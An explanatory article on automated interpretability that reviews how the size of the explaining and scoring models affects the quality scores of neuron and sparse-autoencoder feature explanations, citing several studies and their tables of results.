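# Does a larger language model explain concepts better? Explainer size and explanation quality in automated interpretability

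## How a language model's explanation of a concept is made and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in plain words, what some part of another language model responds to. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make that prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, and interpretability researchers want to know what those values represent. Traditionally, a person looks at the texts that produce a high value at one place in the network, guesses what they have in common, and writes the guess down.

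People cannot inspect every part of a large network by hand because there are far too many. In May 2023 OpenAI proposed having GPT-4, then its most capable model, both guess what each neuron responds to and check the guess. It published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Most later work follows the pattern set by the technical account, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes essentially the same procedure and calls it "classical".

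Because a language model writes the explanations, a larger model might write better ones. OpenAI predicted that explanations would improve as models improved. Testing this prediction requires a way to tell good explanations from bad ones and a clear idea of what "larger" refers to.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and it takes on a value, called its activation, for each token. A high activation means that the neuron responded strongly to the token, given the text before it. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds in several unrelated contexts rather than to one concept, so no short description can cover everything such a neuron responds to.

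Much current work starts from the hypothesis that models encode concepts in combinations of neurons. A feature is one such combination, a direction in the space of the model's activations, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present at each token just as they would measure a neuron's activation. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, but any given feature may not. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" more loosely, for any function that turns the model's internal state into a number. By that definition a neuron is also a feature, and researchers explain both with the same method.

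To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training brings the rebuilt activations closer to the originals while keeping the list sparse. Each entry in the list is a feature. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were typically active at once. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or a model still has to work out what each one means.

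### The explain-and-score pipeline

The subject model is the one whose internals are being studied. The explainer is the language model that writes the explanation. The scorer uses the explanation to try to predict where the concept occurs, and is usually called a simulator when it predicts a strength for every token. Bills and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the subject and GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer.

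Because the roles are separate, researchers can enlarge one model while holding the other two fixed, and Bills and colleagues ran a scaling experiment for each. But *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the same model writes the explanation and then checks it. If someone upgrades that model and the scores rise, the explanations may have improved, or the model may have become better at applying them.

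Researchers first run the subject model over a large body of text and record how strongly each neuron or feature activates on every token. OpenAI used 50,000 texts, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. Even a sample that large contains few examples of rare concepts. In one SAE with 131,000 features, on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated in the sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. Researchers can learn little or nothing about such features.

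Researchers then choose which example texts to show the explainer. The OpenAI team used the 20 texts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, drawn from across the range of activation strengths so that they included cases where the feature responded only weakly. This choice affects how accurate the explanation can be, because the excerpts are the explainer's only information about the feature.

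Researchers then prompt the explainer with text excerpts. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature was active, and after each excerpt they list the activation strength at each marked token. Their prompt also contains a few worked examples for the explainer to imitate. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The explainer receives the excerpts for a new feature in the same format and writes a description, typically 10 to 20 tokens long.

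The explanation is a hypothesis, and the last step tests it. The scorer receives the explanation and a new set of texts, only some of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. Researchers then compare its predictions with the recorded activations. If they match well, the explanation evidently contained enough information to predict the feature's behaviour. If they match poorly, the explanation may be wrong, but the scorer may also be too weak to use it, or the feature may have no simple meaning to describe.

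### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023, Leo Gao of the OpenAI team came across a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that the explanations tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for this work, used a similar feature as an example in a July 2024 post. That feature activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. Its recall is high because it covers every real case, but its precision is low because it also covers bus stops and stop signs. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, with perfect precision but poor recall, because it leaves out "won't".

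**Simulation** is the original score. The scorer reads the explanation and a text and predicts an activation for each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted one, bars denote averages, and the sums run over all tokens of all the test texts, pooled. The score lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the predicted activation always changes in exact proportion to the real one, and 0 is chance level.

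Suppose the test consists of ten tokens, two of which are "stop". The first follows "don't" and has a real activation of 8. The second is in "bus stop" and has an activation of 0, as do the other eight tokens. A simulator given the explanation "the word stop" predicts 10 for both and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of 0.67. Given the correct explanation, it would predict 10 for only the first "stop", and the correlation would be 1. Predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the correlation, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

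The bus stop lowers the score only if it appears in the test. Most simulation tests use a "top-and-random" mix. Choi and colleagues, for instance, take the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly and add 5 at random to penalise broad descriptions. But five random texts will seldom contain a stray "stop". EleutherAI therefore objects that simulation favours recall, since a scorer could mark the word everywhere and still do well.

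Simulation is also more expensive when the scorer is one of the strongest closed models, which is relevant to the question of size. The cheap way to run a simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its own prompt, and the companies behind these models do not release them. Without them, the scorer has to generate its predictions token by token, which Paulo and colleagues estimate costs roughly 30 times as much as the two simpler tests.

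**Detection** tests an explanation on whole texts instead of individual tokens. The scorer judges whether each text fits the explanation, answering 1 or 0, and the detection score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five texts at a time. Their test set for each feature has 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so a scorer that guesses gets about 50%.

Suppose a scorer applies each explanation of the "stop" feature literally in such a test, and 30 of the 100 non-activating texts contain "stop" in some other context. With "the word stop", the scorer correctly accepts all 100 activating texts but wrongly accepts those 30, so it gets 170 of 200 right, or 85%. Suppose also that "won't" comes right before "stop" in 40 of the activating texts. With "stop after don't", the scorer misses those 40 and makes no other mistakes, so it gets 160 of 200 right, or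 80%. The broad explanation scores higher only because of the mix of texts. If only 20 of the activating texts had contained "won't stop", the narrow explanation would have scored 90%.

Thirty is also a high estimate of how many of the hundred non-activating texts would contain "stop". Most features are active in less than 0.1% of text, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so non-activating texts picked at random rarely have anything to do with the concept. If only one of the hundred contained "stop", the broad explanation would score 99.5%. Both Paulo and colleagues and EleutherAI discuss a harder test, which takes its non-activating texts from the contexts of similar features.

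**Fuzzing** keeps the yes-or-no format but applies it to tokens. The scorer gets texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the version EleutherAI described in 2024, there are 70 texts that all activate the feature, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with other tokens marked. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correctly marked texts and the accuracy on wrongly marked ones. Always answering "yes" then scores 50%, which is chance. Some studies, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. For detection, this is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one, and chance is 0.5.

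Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. The explanation "the word stop" would score very well on fuzzing, because wrong marks placed at random almost never land on an irrelevant "stop". Paulo and colleagues report a similar real case, in which an explanation beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of token, but the description was too vague for it to identify which whole texts would activate the feature. All of these scores concern where a concept occurs. Intervention scoring instead compares the explanation with what the subject model writes when researchers artificially change the feature.

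Paulo and colleagues checked the theoretical chance levels by scoring random explanations. The medians were about as expected, at 0.51 for fuzzing, 0.51 for detection and −0.02 for simulation. But a random explanation only shows what a scorer gets when it relies on the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, and found that the answers could be worked out from the test texts alone. The site had cut most of the activating texts so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because the site does not store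 them. The few items that could show whether the scorers used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. Still, a score of 0.8 does not prove that the scorer relied on the explanation, and Chen recommends publishing, next to every score, the best result that a rule can get without the explanation.

### What "size" can mean

The simplest measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of adjustable values set in training. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model family, comes in several sizes, including 8 billion and 70 billion, and interpretability studies often compare these two. Parameter count doesn't reflect how precisely each parameter is stored. For many of their experiments, Paulo and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, which reduces the memory it needs without changing the count.

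Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It usually grows with the parameter count, but a small model trained for much longer, on more text, can be better than an older model several times as large.

Neither figure is public for the strongest closed models. Atkinson and Feucht report only that GPT-4 "is thought to have" about 1.75 trillion parameters. That leaves general capability, judged by benchmark results or by a model's place in its developer's range, which writers often treat as the same thing as size. In 2023 OpenAI wrote about using "larger models" as explainers and, in the next sentence, about the explainer's "capabilities". Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini because both sit below the top tier of their families, then described them as comparable in size, though Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the parameter counts.

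Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B is close to a test of size alone, because the two models share a developer and a training recipe. If Llama 3.1 70B is instead compared with a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer, training data and style of answering also differ, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which model has more parameters or how many more.

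## Experiments that change only the explaining model

Researchers test the explainer alone by giving several models the same features and example texts, then scoring every explanation with the same scorer. If the average scores differ by more than chance would produce, some models' explanations are more useful than others', at least to that scorer. Early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, found that larger explainers do better but that the improvement fades around 70 billion parameters. Later experiments, with newer models and different scores, also found that stronger explainers do better, but cast doubt on whether the improvement fades.

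### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Bills and colleagues ran the first such test on GPT-2 neurons in 2023, using explainers of different sizes. According to OpenAI, the average score rose with the explainer's capability, and Atkinson and Feucht write in their class notes that it rose slowly. Bills and colleagues also had contractors write explanations, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than theirs.

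One likely reason for the slow rise is that few neurons have a meaning short enough to write down. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. The OpenAI team got a much bigger improvement by keeping its explainer and looking for directions that were easier to explain. It started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. The team had optimised them for the same score it reported, so the comparison favours them, but none of the explainer swaps described below raised a simulation score by nearly as much.

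The neurons' low scores also make it unclear what a better explainer improves. For 400 of these neurons, Chen found that GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five texts scored 0.227, because OpenAI's files list each neuron's top-activating texts first. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score. Still, someone who could identify the active texts but not the words that mattered in them would have beaten GPT-4. A larger explainer could therefore raise the average just by naming a neuron's general subject more reliably.

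In July 2024 EleutherAI repeated the comparison on features from a GPT-2 SAE, which had about 132,000 in total. Language models explained 350 features, and team member Gonçalo Paulo explained 35 by hand. The team scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing, separately for each tenth of the activation range, with random explanations as a baseline. Better models wrote better explanations, and open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' explanations were similar to Paulo's, a more favourable result for the models than OpenAI's a year earlier.

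That agreement is weak evidence because 35 features give wide error bars. The EleutherAI team also pointed out that people don't always write explanations with detection and fuzzing in mind, and that an explanation a person finds good may need a different kind of score.

### Three models and a person on the same test

Paulo and colleagues published a fuller version of the experiment in October 2024 and again at a machine learning conference in 2025. They used more than 500 features and drew each feature's activating test texts equally from every tenth of its activation range. The explainers were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person explained 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover only 100. The scorer was apparently Llama 3.1 70B throughout, since the 70B row below repeats the paper's standard results for a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight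 Google model.

The paper also has an embedding score, which doesn't need a scorer that answers questions. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, and the score is the probability that an activating text lies closer to the explanation than a non-activating text. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The figures are medians across features, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

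| Explanation written by | Fuzzing | Embedding | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.70 (0.58–0.81) | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) |
| A person | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.36 (0.32–0.39) |
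| Random explanation | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | −0.02 (−0.02–0.00) |

A fuzzing score of 0.70 sounds like 92% of 0.76, but an explanation chosen at random already gets 0.51. What an explainer contributes is the gain above that. On fuzzing, the 8B model gains 0.19 and the 70B model gains 0.25:

$$\frac{0.70-0.51}{0.76-0.51}=\frac{0.19}{0.25}=76\%$$

The paper rounds its medians to two decimals, so the true share could be from 72% to 80%. The same calculation for the other scores gives the following shares of the 70B model's gain.

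| Explanation written by | Fuzzing | Embedding | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 119% | 104% | 103% |
| A person | 96% | 125% | 100% | 123% |

A model with about a ninth of the parameters therefore gives between three quarters and nine tenths of the benefit. The larger model looks better if you count mistakes. At the median, the scorer misjudges 30 fuzzing items in 100 with the 8B model's explanation and 24 with the 70B model's, a fifth fewer. The 8B row is also the least certain in the table, because its fuzzing and detection figures are identical to those in the paper's separate comparison of scorers.

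Fuzzing scores vary far more between features than between explainers. The middle half of the 70B Llama's scores spans 0.19, about three times the gap between the two Llamas' medians. That gap is still credible because each median covers hundreds of features, but the differences of 0.01 among the 70B Llama, Claude and the person are too small to rank them.

The simulation scores don't fit the idea that models have caught up with people. On simulation, the scoring method OpenAI used in 2023, the person scores 0.36 and Claude scores 0.30, and their middle ranges only just touch. Those ranges are surprisingly narrow, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Paulo and colleagues discuss single features with simulation scores of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73. They picked these features because the scoring methods gave conflicting results, but I would still expect wider ranges in the table.

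### Whether the benefit levels off

Paulo and colleagues conclude that a larger explainer writes better explanations but that the benefit "tends to saturate", because Claude and the 70B Llama score nearly the same. This matters in practice because EleutherAI had estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about six and a half times as much as Llama for the same features.

Three explainers are too few to establish a levelling-off. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements at many sizes, that predicts the score at sizes nobody has tried. A common form for a quantity that approaches a ceiling is

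$$s(N)=s_{\max}-b\,N^{-c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $s_{\max}$ is the ceiling, and $b$ and $c$ control how far below it small models start and how quickly larger ones close the gap. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three rising points, so three points can't test it. Here there are only two, because Anthropic has not published the parameter count of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

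The two known sizes are equally consistent with steady growth. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the median fuzzing score rises by 0.06, or about 0.064 for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that rate continued, a model with 700 billion parameters would score about 0.82. Claude's score of 0.75 is inconsistent with this projection only if Claude is much larger than 70 billion parameters and the prompt suited it as well as it suited Llama. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have scored higher with a prompt tuned for it.

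Even if the plateau is real, it could come from something other than the explainers. All of them saw excerpts of 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. A bigger explainer can't recover a pattern that its excerpts leave out. Other features have no simple pattern in the texts that activate them. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, and its detection score is only 0.6. The human explainer, working from similar evidence, scored about the same as the two stronger models on fuzzing and detection, which fits this reading.

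The tests may also hide improvements. When the non-activating texts are picked at random, an explanation that specifies "stop" after "don't" or "won't" scores little higher than one that gives only the word "stop". Paulo and colleagues note earlier findings that many explanations don't distinguish a feature from similar ones. If larger explainers mainly add that kind of precision, their scores on these tests would barely rise.

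Chen found that fuzzing in the current version of Delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, always marks the same position in the wrongly marked texts. A scorer that picked up on this would raise every explainer's score and shrink the gaps between them. The score of 0.51 for random explanations is no evidence that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the choice of explainer changes an individual feature's score. They had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini explain the same features of two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used Gemini Flash to score both sets of explanations. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature gets the same score whichever model explains it, and they count values below 0.5 as poor.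 The correlation was highest with detection scoring, at 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus. It was 0.57 and 0.44 with simulation, and only 0.30 and 0.13 with fuzzing, where both margins of error included zero.

Fuzzing scores were nearly as unstable when the team only reworded an explanation, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.27. Two explainers that word their explanations differently could therefore get different fuzzing scores for a feature both had identified correctly. This matters because the saturation claim rests partly on fuzzing, the score on which the 8B model falls furthest behind.

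Averages over many features are steadier than single scores, but they still depend on the texts used. In the Pythia experiments, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, a range almost as wide as the 0.04 difference between Paulo and colleagues' 8B and 70B explainers. Their comparison is still valid because they tested all their explainers on the same texts, but it would be a mistake to fit one curve to scores for different explainers from different papers.

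### Newer explainers and tests that reward precision

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compared six explainers in a single set-up, from Llama 3.2 1B up to GPT-4o. They used 1,000 features from one layer of a subject model and had GPT-4o mini do all the judging. Their clarity score works in the opposite direction from detection. The judge writes new texts from the explanation, and the subject model reads them alongside ordinary texts picked at random. If $p$ is the probability that a newly written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, then

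$$\text{clarity}=|2p-1|$$

so chance is 0, and a clarity of 0.61 corresponds to a probability of about 80%. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts, which the judge has sorted by whether they contain the concept. It is the closest of the four to detection. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts with the concept, and faithfulness measures how far amplifying the feature makes the subject model write about it.

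| Explainer | Responsiveness | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters, partly because the 1B model often failed to format its answers consistently. Above 3 billion the gains are small, and faithfulness stops improving after 70 billion. On responsiveness, GPT-4o scores only 0.02 higher than the 70B Llama, much as Paulo and colleagues' results would suggest. Clarity, however, rises by 0.04 from the 8B to the 70B Llama and by another 0.07 from the 70B Llama to GPT-4o, so the larger gain comes after the point where a plateau was expected.

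The Llama models in this comparison belong to three different releases, so they differ in more than size. The judge also comes from the same developer as the two explainers with the highest clarity, and may work better with their wording. Puri and colleagues warn that scores vary widely from feature to feature.

One of their examples shows that a vague explanation can be good enough for recognising a concept but useless for producing it, which is why clarity might keep rising when responsiveness hardly does. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its description was just "belt". The description works well enough on existing texts, and the feature scores high on responsiveness and purity. But a model asked to write new texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

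*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest explainers. The paper is mainly about an explainer the team trained, but it compares that explainer with three other models, using their explanations of the same features from Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote the site's default explanations, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, wrote the others. GPT-5.4 mini evaluated the explanations on two measures, each scored from 0 to 100. Generative accuracy measures whether a model can use the explanation to write texts that activate the feature, and the input score measures how accurately the explanation captures the inputs that activate it. The team tested two layers, here called A and B, in each of three subject models.

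| Subject model and layer | Generative accuracy: GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Input score: GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, A | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 62.7 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, B | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, A | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
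| Gemma 2 27B, A | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, B | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 46.7 |

For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two newer models raise generative accuracy by 60% to 90% over GPT-4o mini. This gain starts from about the level where Paulo and colleagues saw the benefit of larger explainers run out, since Puri and colleagues found GPT-4o mini roughly equal to a 70B Llama. The default explanations can be too broad. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to code in the Dart programming language, but its default explanation is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML template, written to fit that description, didn't activate the feature at all.

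The gains are much smaller for Gemma 2 27B, and in one of its layers GPT-5 does slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini on generative accuracy. Gemma's features come from an SAE with 131,000 features, compared with 16,000 and 32,000 for the other two subject models. This may partly explain the smaller gains, since Puri and colleagues found that features in larger SAEs are harder to describe precisely.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 score within about three points of each other on generative accuracy everywhere except in that one layer, so there could be a new plateau at a higher level. But neither developer has published a parameter count, and the models differ from GPT-4o-mini in generation and presumably also in size. If Neuronpedia changed its prompt or its selection of example texts between the default explanations and the newer ones, some of the jump is due to that change.

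Tests that ask a model to write new texts are also biased towards narrow explanations. In EleutherAI's example of a "stop" feature, a model that wrote only sentences containing "don't stop" would activate the feature every time, so the test would not reveal that the explanation had left out "won't". A stronger explainer could therefore raise its generative accuracy by precisely describing only the most obvious part of a feature. Detection would catch that omission, but neither Puri and colleagues nor He and colleagues used detection or fuzzing to compare their explainers. The evidence for a plateau on those two scores still comes only from Paulo and colleagues' three models, all from 2024.

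## Experiments that change only the scoring model

Bills and colleagues wrote that their highest-scoring explanations account for most of each neuron's strongest activity "according to GPT-4". Another scorer could have given the same explanations different scores. To measure the scorer's effect, researchers keep the explanations fixed and have several models score them. Larger scorers usually give higher scores, so when a study enlarges both the explainer and the scorer, some of the gain may come from the scorer rather than from better explanations.

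### Why one explanation gets several scores

A scorer has to judge many texts against a short explanation, whose wording often leaves some cases unclear. Paulo and colleagues prompt their scorers with worked examples, one of which uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." In that example, a text that names a tight end counts as a match, and so does one about a tackle and a guard, but one about a defensive end does not. The wording doesn't account for the difference between the last two, since both name positions other than tight end. The likeliest reason is that the tackle and the guard play on offence, as tight ends do. A scorer without this knowledge, or one that takes "specifically" too literally, will make mistakes that lower the explanation's score.

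Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same set of explanations. Llama 3.1 70B apparently wrote them, since the 70B column below again repeats the paper's standard results. The figures are medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Test | Scored by Llama 3.1 8B | Scored by Llama 3.1 70B | Scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
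| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

All three scores rise when the scorer changes from the 8B to the 70B Llama. With Claude as the scorer, fuzzing stays the same and detection falls slightly, but simulation rises another 0.04, a little more than it rose between the two Llamas.

Claude's detection scores are also more spread out than the 70B Llama's. Claude's lower quartile is 0.58, compared with 0.63 for Llama, but its upper quartile is slightly higher. Perhaps Claude applies each explanation more strictly, which would raise the scores of accurate explanations and lower those of vague ones. If so, its lower median doesn't make it a worse scorer, because researchers use scorers to tell good explanations from bad ones.

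### Why simulation still separates strong scorers

Paulo and colleagues attribute Claude's lead on simulation to the task's greater complexity. By EleutherAI's count, a scorer writes about 12 tokens, a short list of ones and zeros, to judge five texts by detection or fuzzing, and about 1,600 to simulate five texts. In simulation, the scorer also has to work out for itself which tokens to consider, whereas in fuzzing they are marked.

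Small differences in skill have a large effect on scores in such a task because features are rarely active. Suppose a test has 1,000 tokens and the feature is active, always at the same strength, on 10 of them. A simulator that finds all 10 but wrongly marks 10 others is right about 99% of the tokens, and its simulation score is 0.70. If it wrongly marks 20 others, it is still right about 98% of the tokens, but its score drops to 0.57.

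Predicting how strongly a feature activates probably matters less than predicting whether it activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor that knew only whether a feature was active, and guessed its average strength whenever it was, would capture most of the variation. If they are right, stronger simulators do better mainly because they identify which tokens activate the feature.

Once a scorer understands the wording and the task, its remaining errors on detection and fuzzing probably come from what the explanation leaves out or gets wrong. No scorer, however large, can tell from the explanation "stop after don't" that the feature also responds to "won't stop". Picking non-activating texts at random further reduces the advantage of a larger scorer, since a mediocre one can already reject most of them.

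Harder tests might reveal more of a strong scorer's advantage, but their results can be harder to interpret. When EleutherAI tried detection with non-activating texts drawn from the ten most similar features, balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. The team did not attribute the drop to the scorer alone. Similar features are often active on the same texts, and the team had not removed those texts, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

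Ordinary fuzzing also seems to have been too hard for the scorers of 2024. The EleutherAI team inspected features by hand and found that fuzzing "utterly fails" on wrongly marked texts. It suspected that the scorer, Llama 3 70B by default, was not capable enough for the task. This worried the team because the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens, which should be easy to reject.

OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2 neurons had similar results. Atkinson and Feucht write that larger simulators did better but still did worse than people. Some of the low scores in 2023 must therefore come from mistakes in applying the explanations, though it's unclear how many. Researchers can also get a better simulator by fine-tuning an 8B model for the task instead of using a larger model.

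### Converting one scorer's results into another's

EleutherAI compared scorers of different sizes on the same explanations. The scores depended on the size of the scorer, but explanations that did well with one scorer tended to do well with another. The team suggested that, with more data, one could estimate a calibration curve for converting one model's scores into another's.

Researchers could have both a small and a large scorer judge a few hundred explanations, then fit a curve that predicts the large scorer's result from the small one's. They could then score the remaining explanations with only the small scorer, which takes less compute. Such a curve would also make it safer to compare two papers that used different scorers. If one scorer rates every explanation 0.06 lower than another, the two are perfectly correlated, but a reader comparing their results would see a difference caused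 by the scorers rather than the explanations.

Such a curve works only if it is the same for every explainer. For example, an 8B scorer might miss the finer points of a large explainer's detailed description and give it 0.70, the same score it gives a small explainer's coarse description. A 70B scorer might give the detailed description 0.80 and the coarse one 0.72. Any curve would map both scores of 0.70 to the same value, so it could not recover that difference. A curve fitted only to the large explainer's descriptions would overrate the small explainer and hide the difference that a study of explainer size is trying to measure.

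### Small scorers that answer no questions

The embedding score doesn't depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, because it only measures how similar each text's embedding is to the explanation's. Paulo and colleagues chose a model with 400 million parameters because it gave similar scores to one with 7 billion and could process more texts. They say they had not investigated the method enough.

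With this tiny scorer, the explainers still rank in a plausible order, which from worst to best is the 8B Llama, the 70B Llama, Claude and the person. With fuzzing, which uses a scorer about 175 times as large, the 70B Llama is level with Claude and the person. A scorer evidently doesn't have to be large to detect differences between explainers.

The embedding model may be detecting other differences, though. Across 600 features, embedding scores have a rank correlation of only 0.41 with fuzzing scores and 0.33 with simulation scores. Of the three sampling methods Paulo and colleagues tried, showing the explainer only the texts with the highest activations led to the best embedding scores and the worst fuzzing scores. They found that the resulting explanations tend to be concise and specific but miss weaker activations, so the embedding model may just be better at matching short, focused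 descriptions.

The surprisal score shows that a big scorer does not remove this dependence on the type of test. It uses a 70B Llama without chat training, and measures how much the explanation helps that model predict a text:

$$I(x)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $z$ is the explanation and $\tilde z$ is a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences." The score is the probability that $I$ is higher for an activating text than for a non-activating one. Surprisal scores have a rank correlation of 0.79 with the 400-million-parameter model's embedding scores, but only 0.30 with fuzzing and 0.20 with simulation. In these results, the scorer's task matters more than its size.

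### Separating the explainer's share from the scorer's

In Paulo and colleagues' 2025 results, the fuzzing score rises by 0.06 when either the explainer or the scorer grows from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Anyone who upgrades a single model used for both jobs can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

A crossed design can separate the effects of the explainer and the scorer. Every explainer writes an explanation for every feature, and every scorer judges every explanation on the same test texts. For each feature, researchers then compare explainers under the same scorer, and scorers on the same explanation.

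Together, the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper cover all four combinations of the two Llamas as explainer and scorer. In one row of the 2024 version, the 8B model fills both roles, and the score is 0.67 on both tests.

| Explainer | Fuzzing: 8B scorer | Fuzzing: 70B scorer | Detection: 8B scorer | Detection: 70B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

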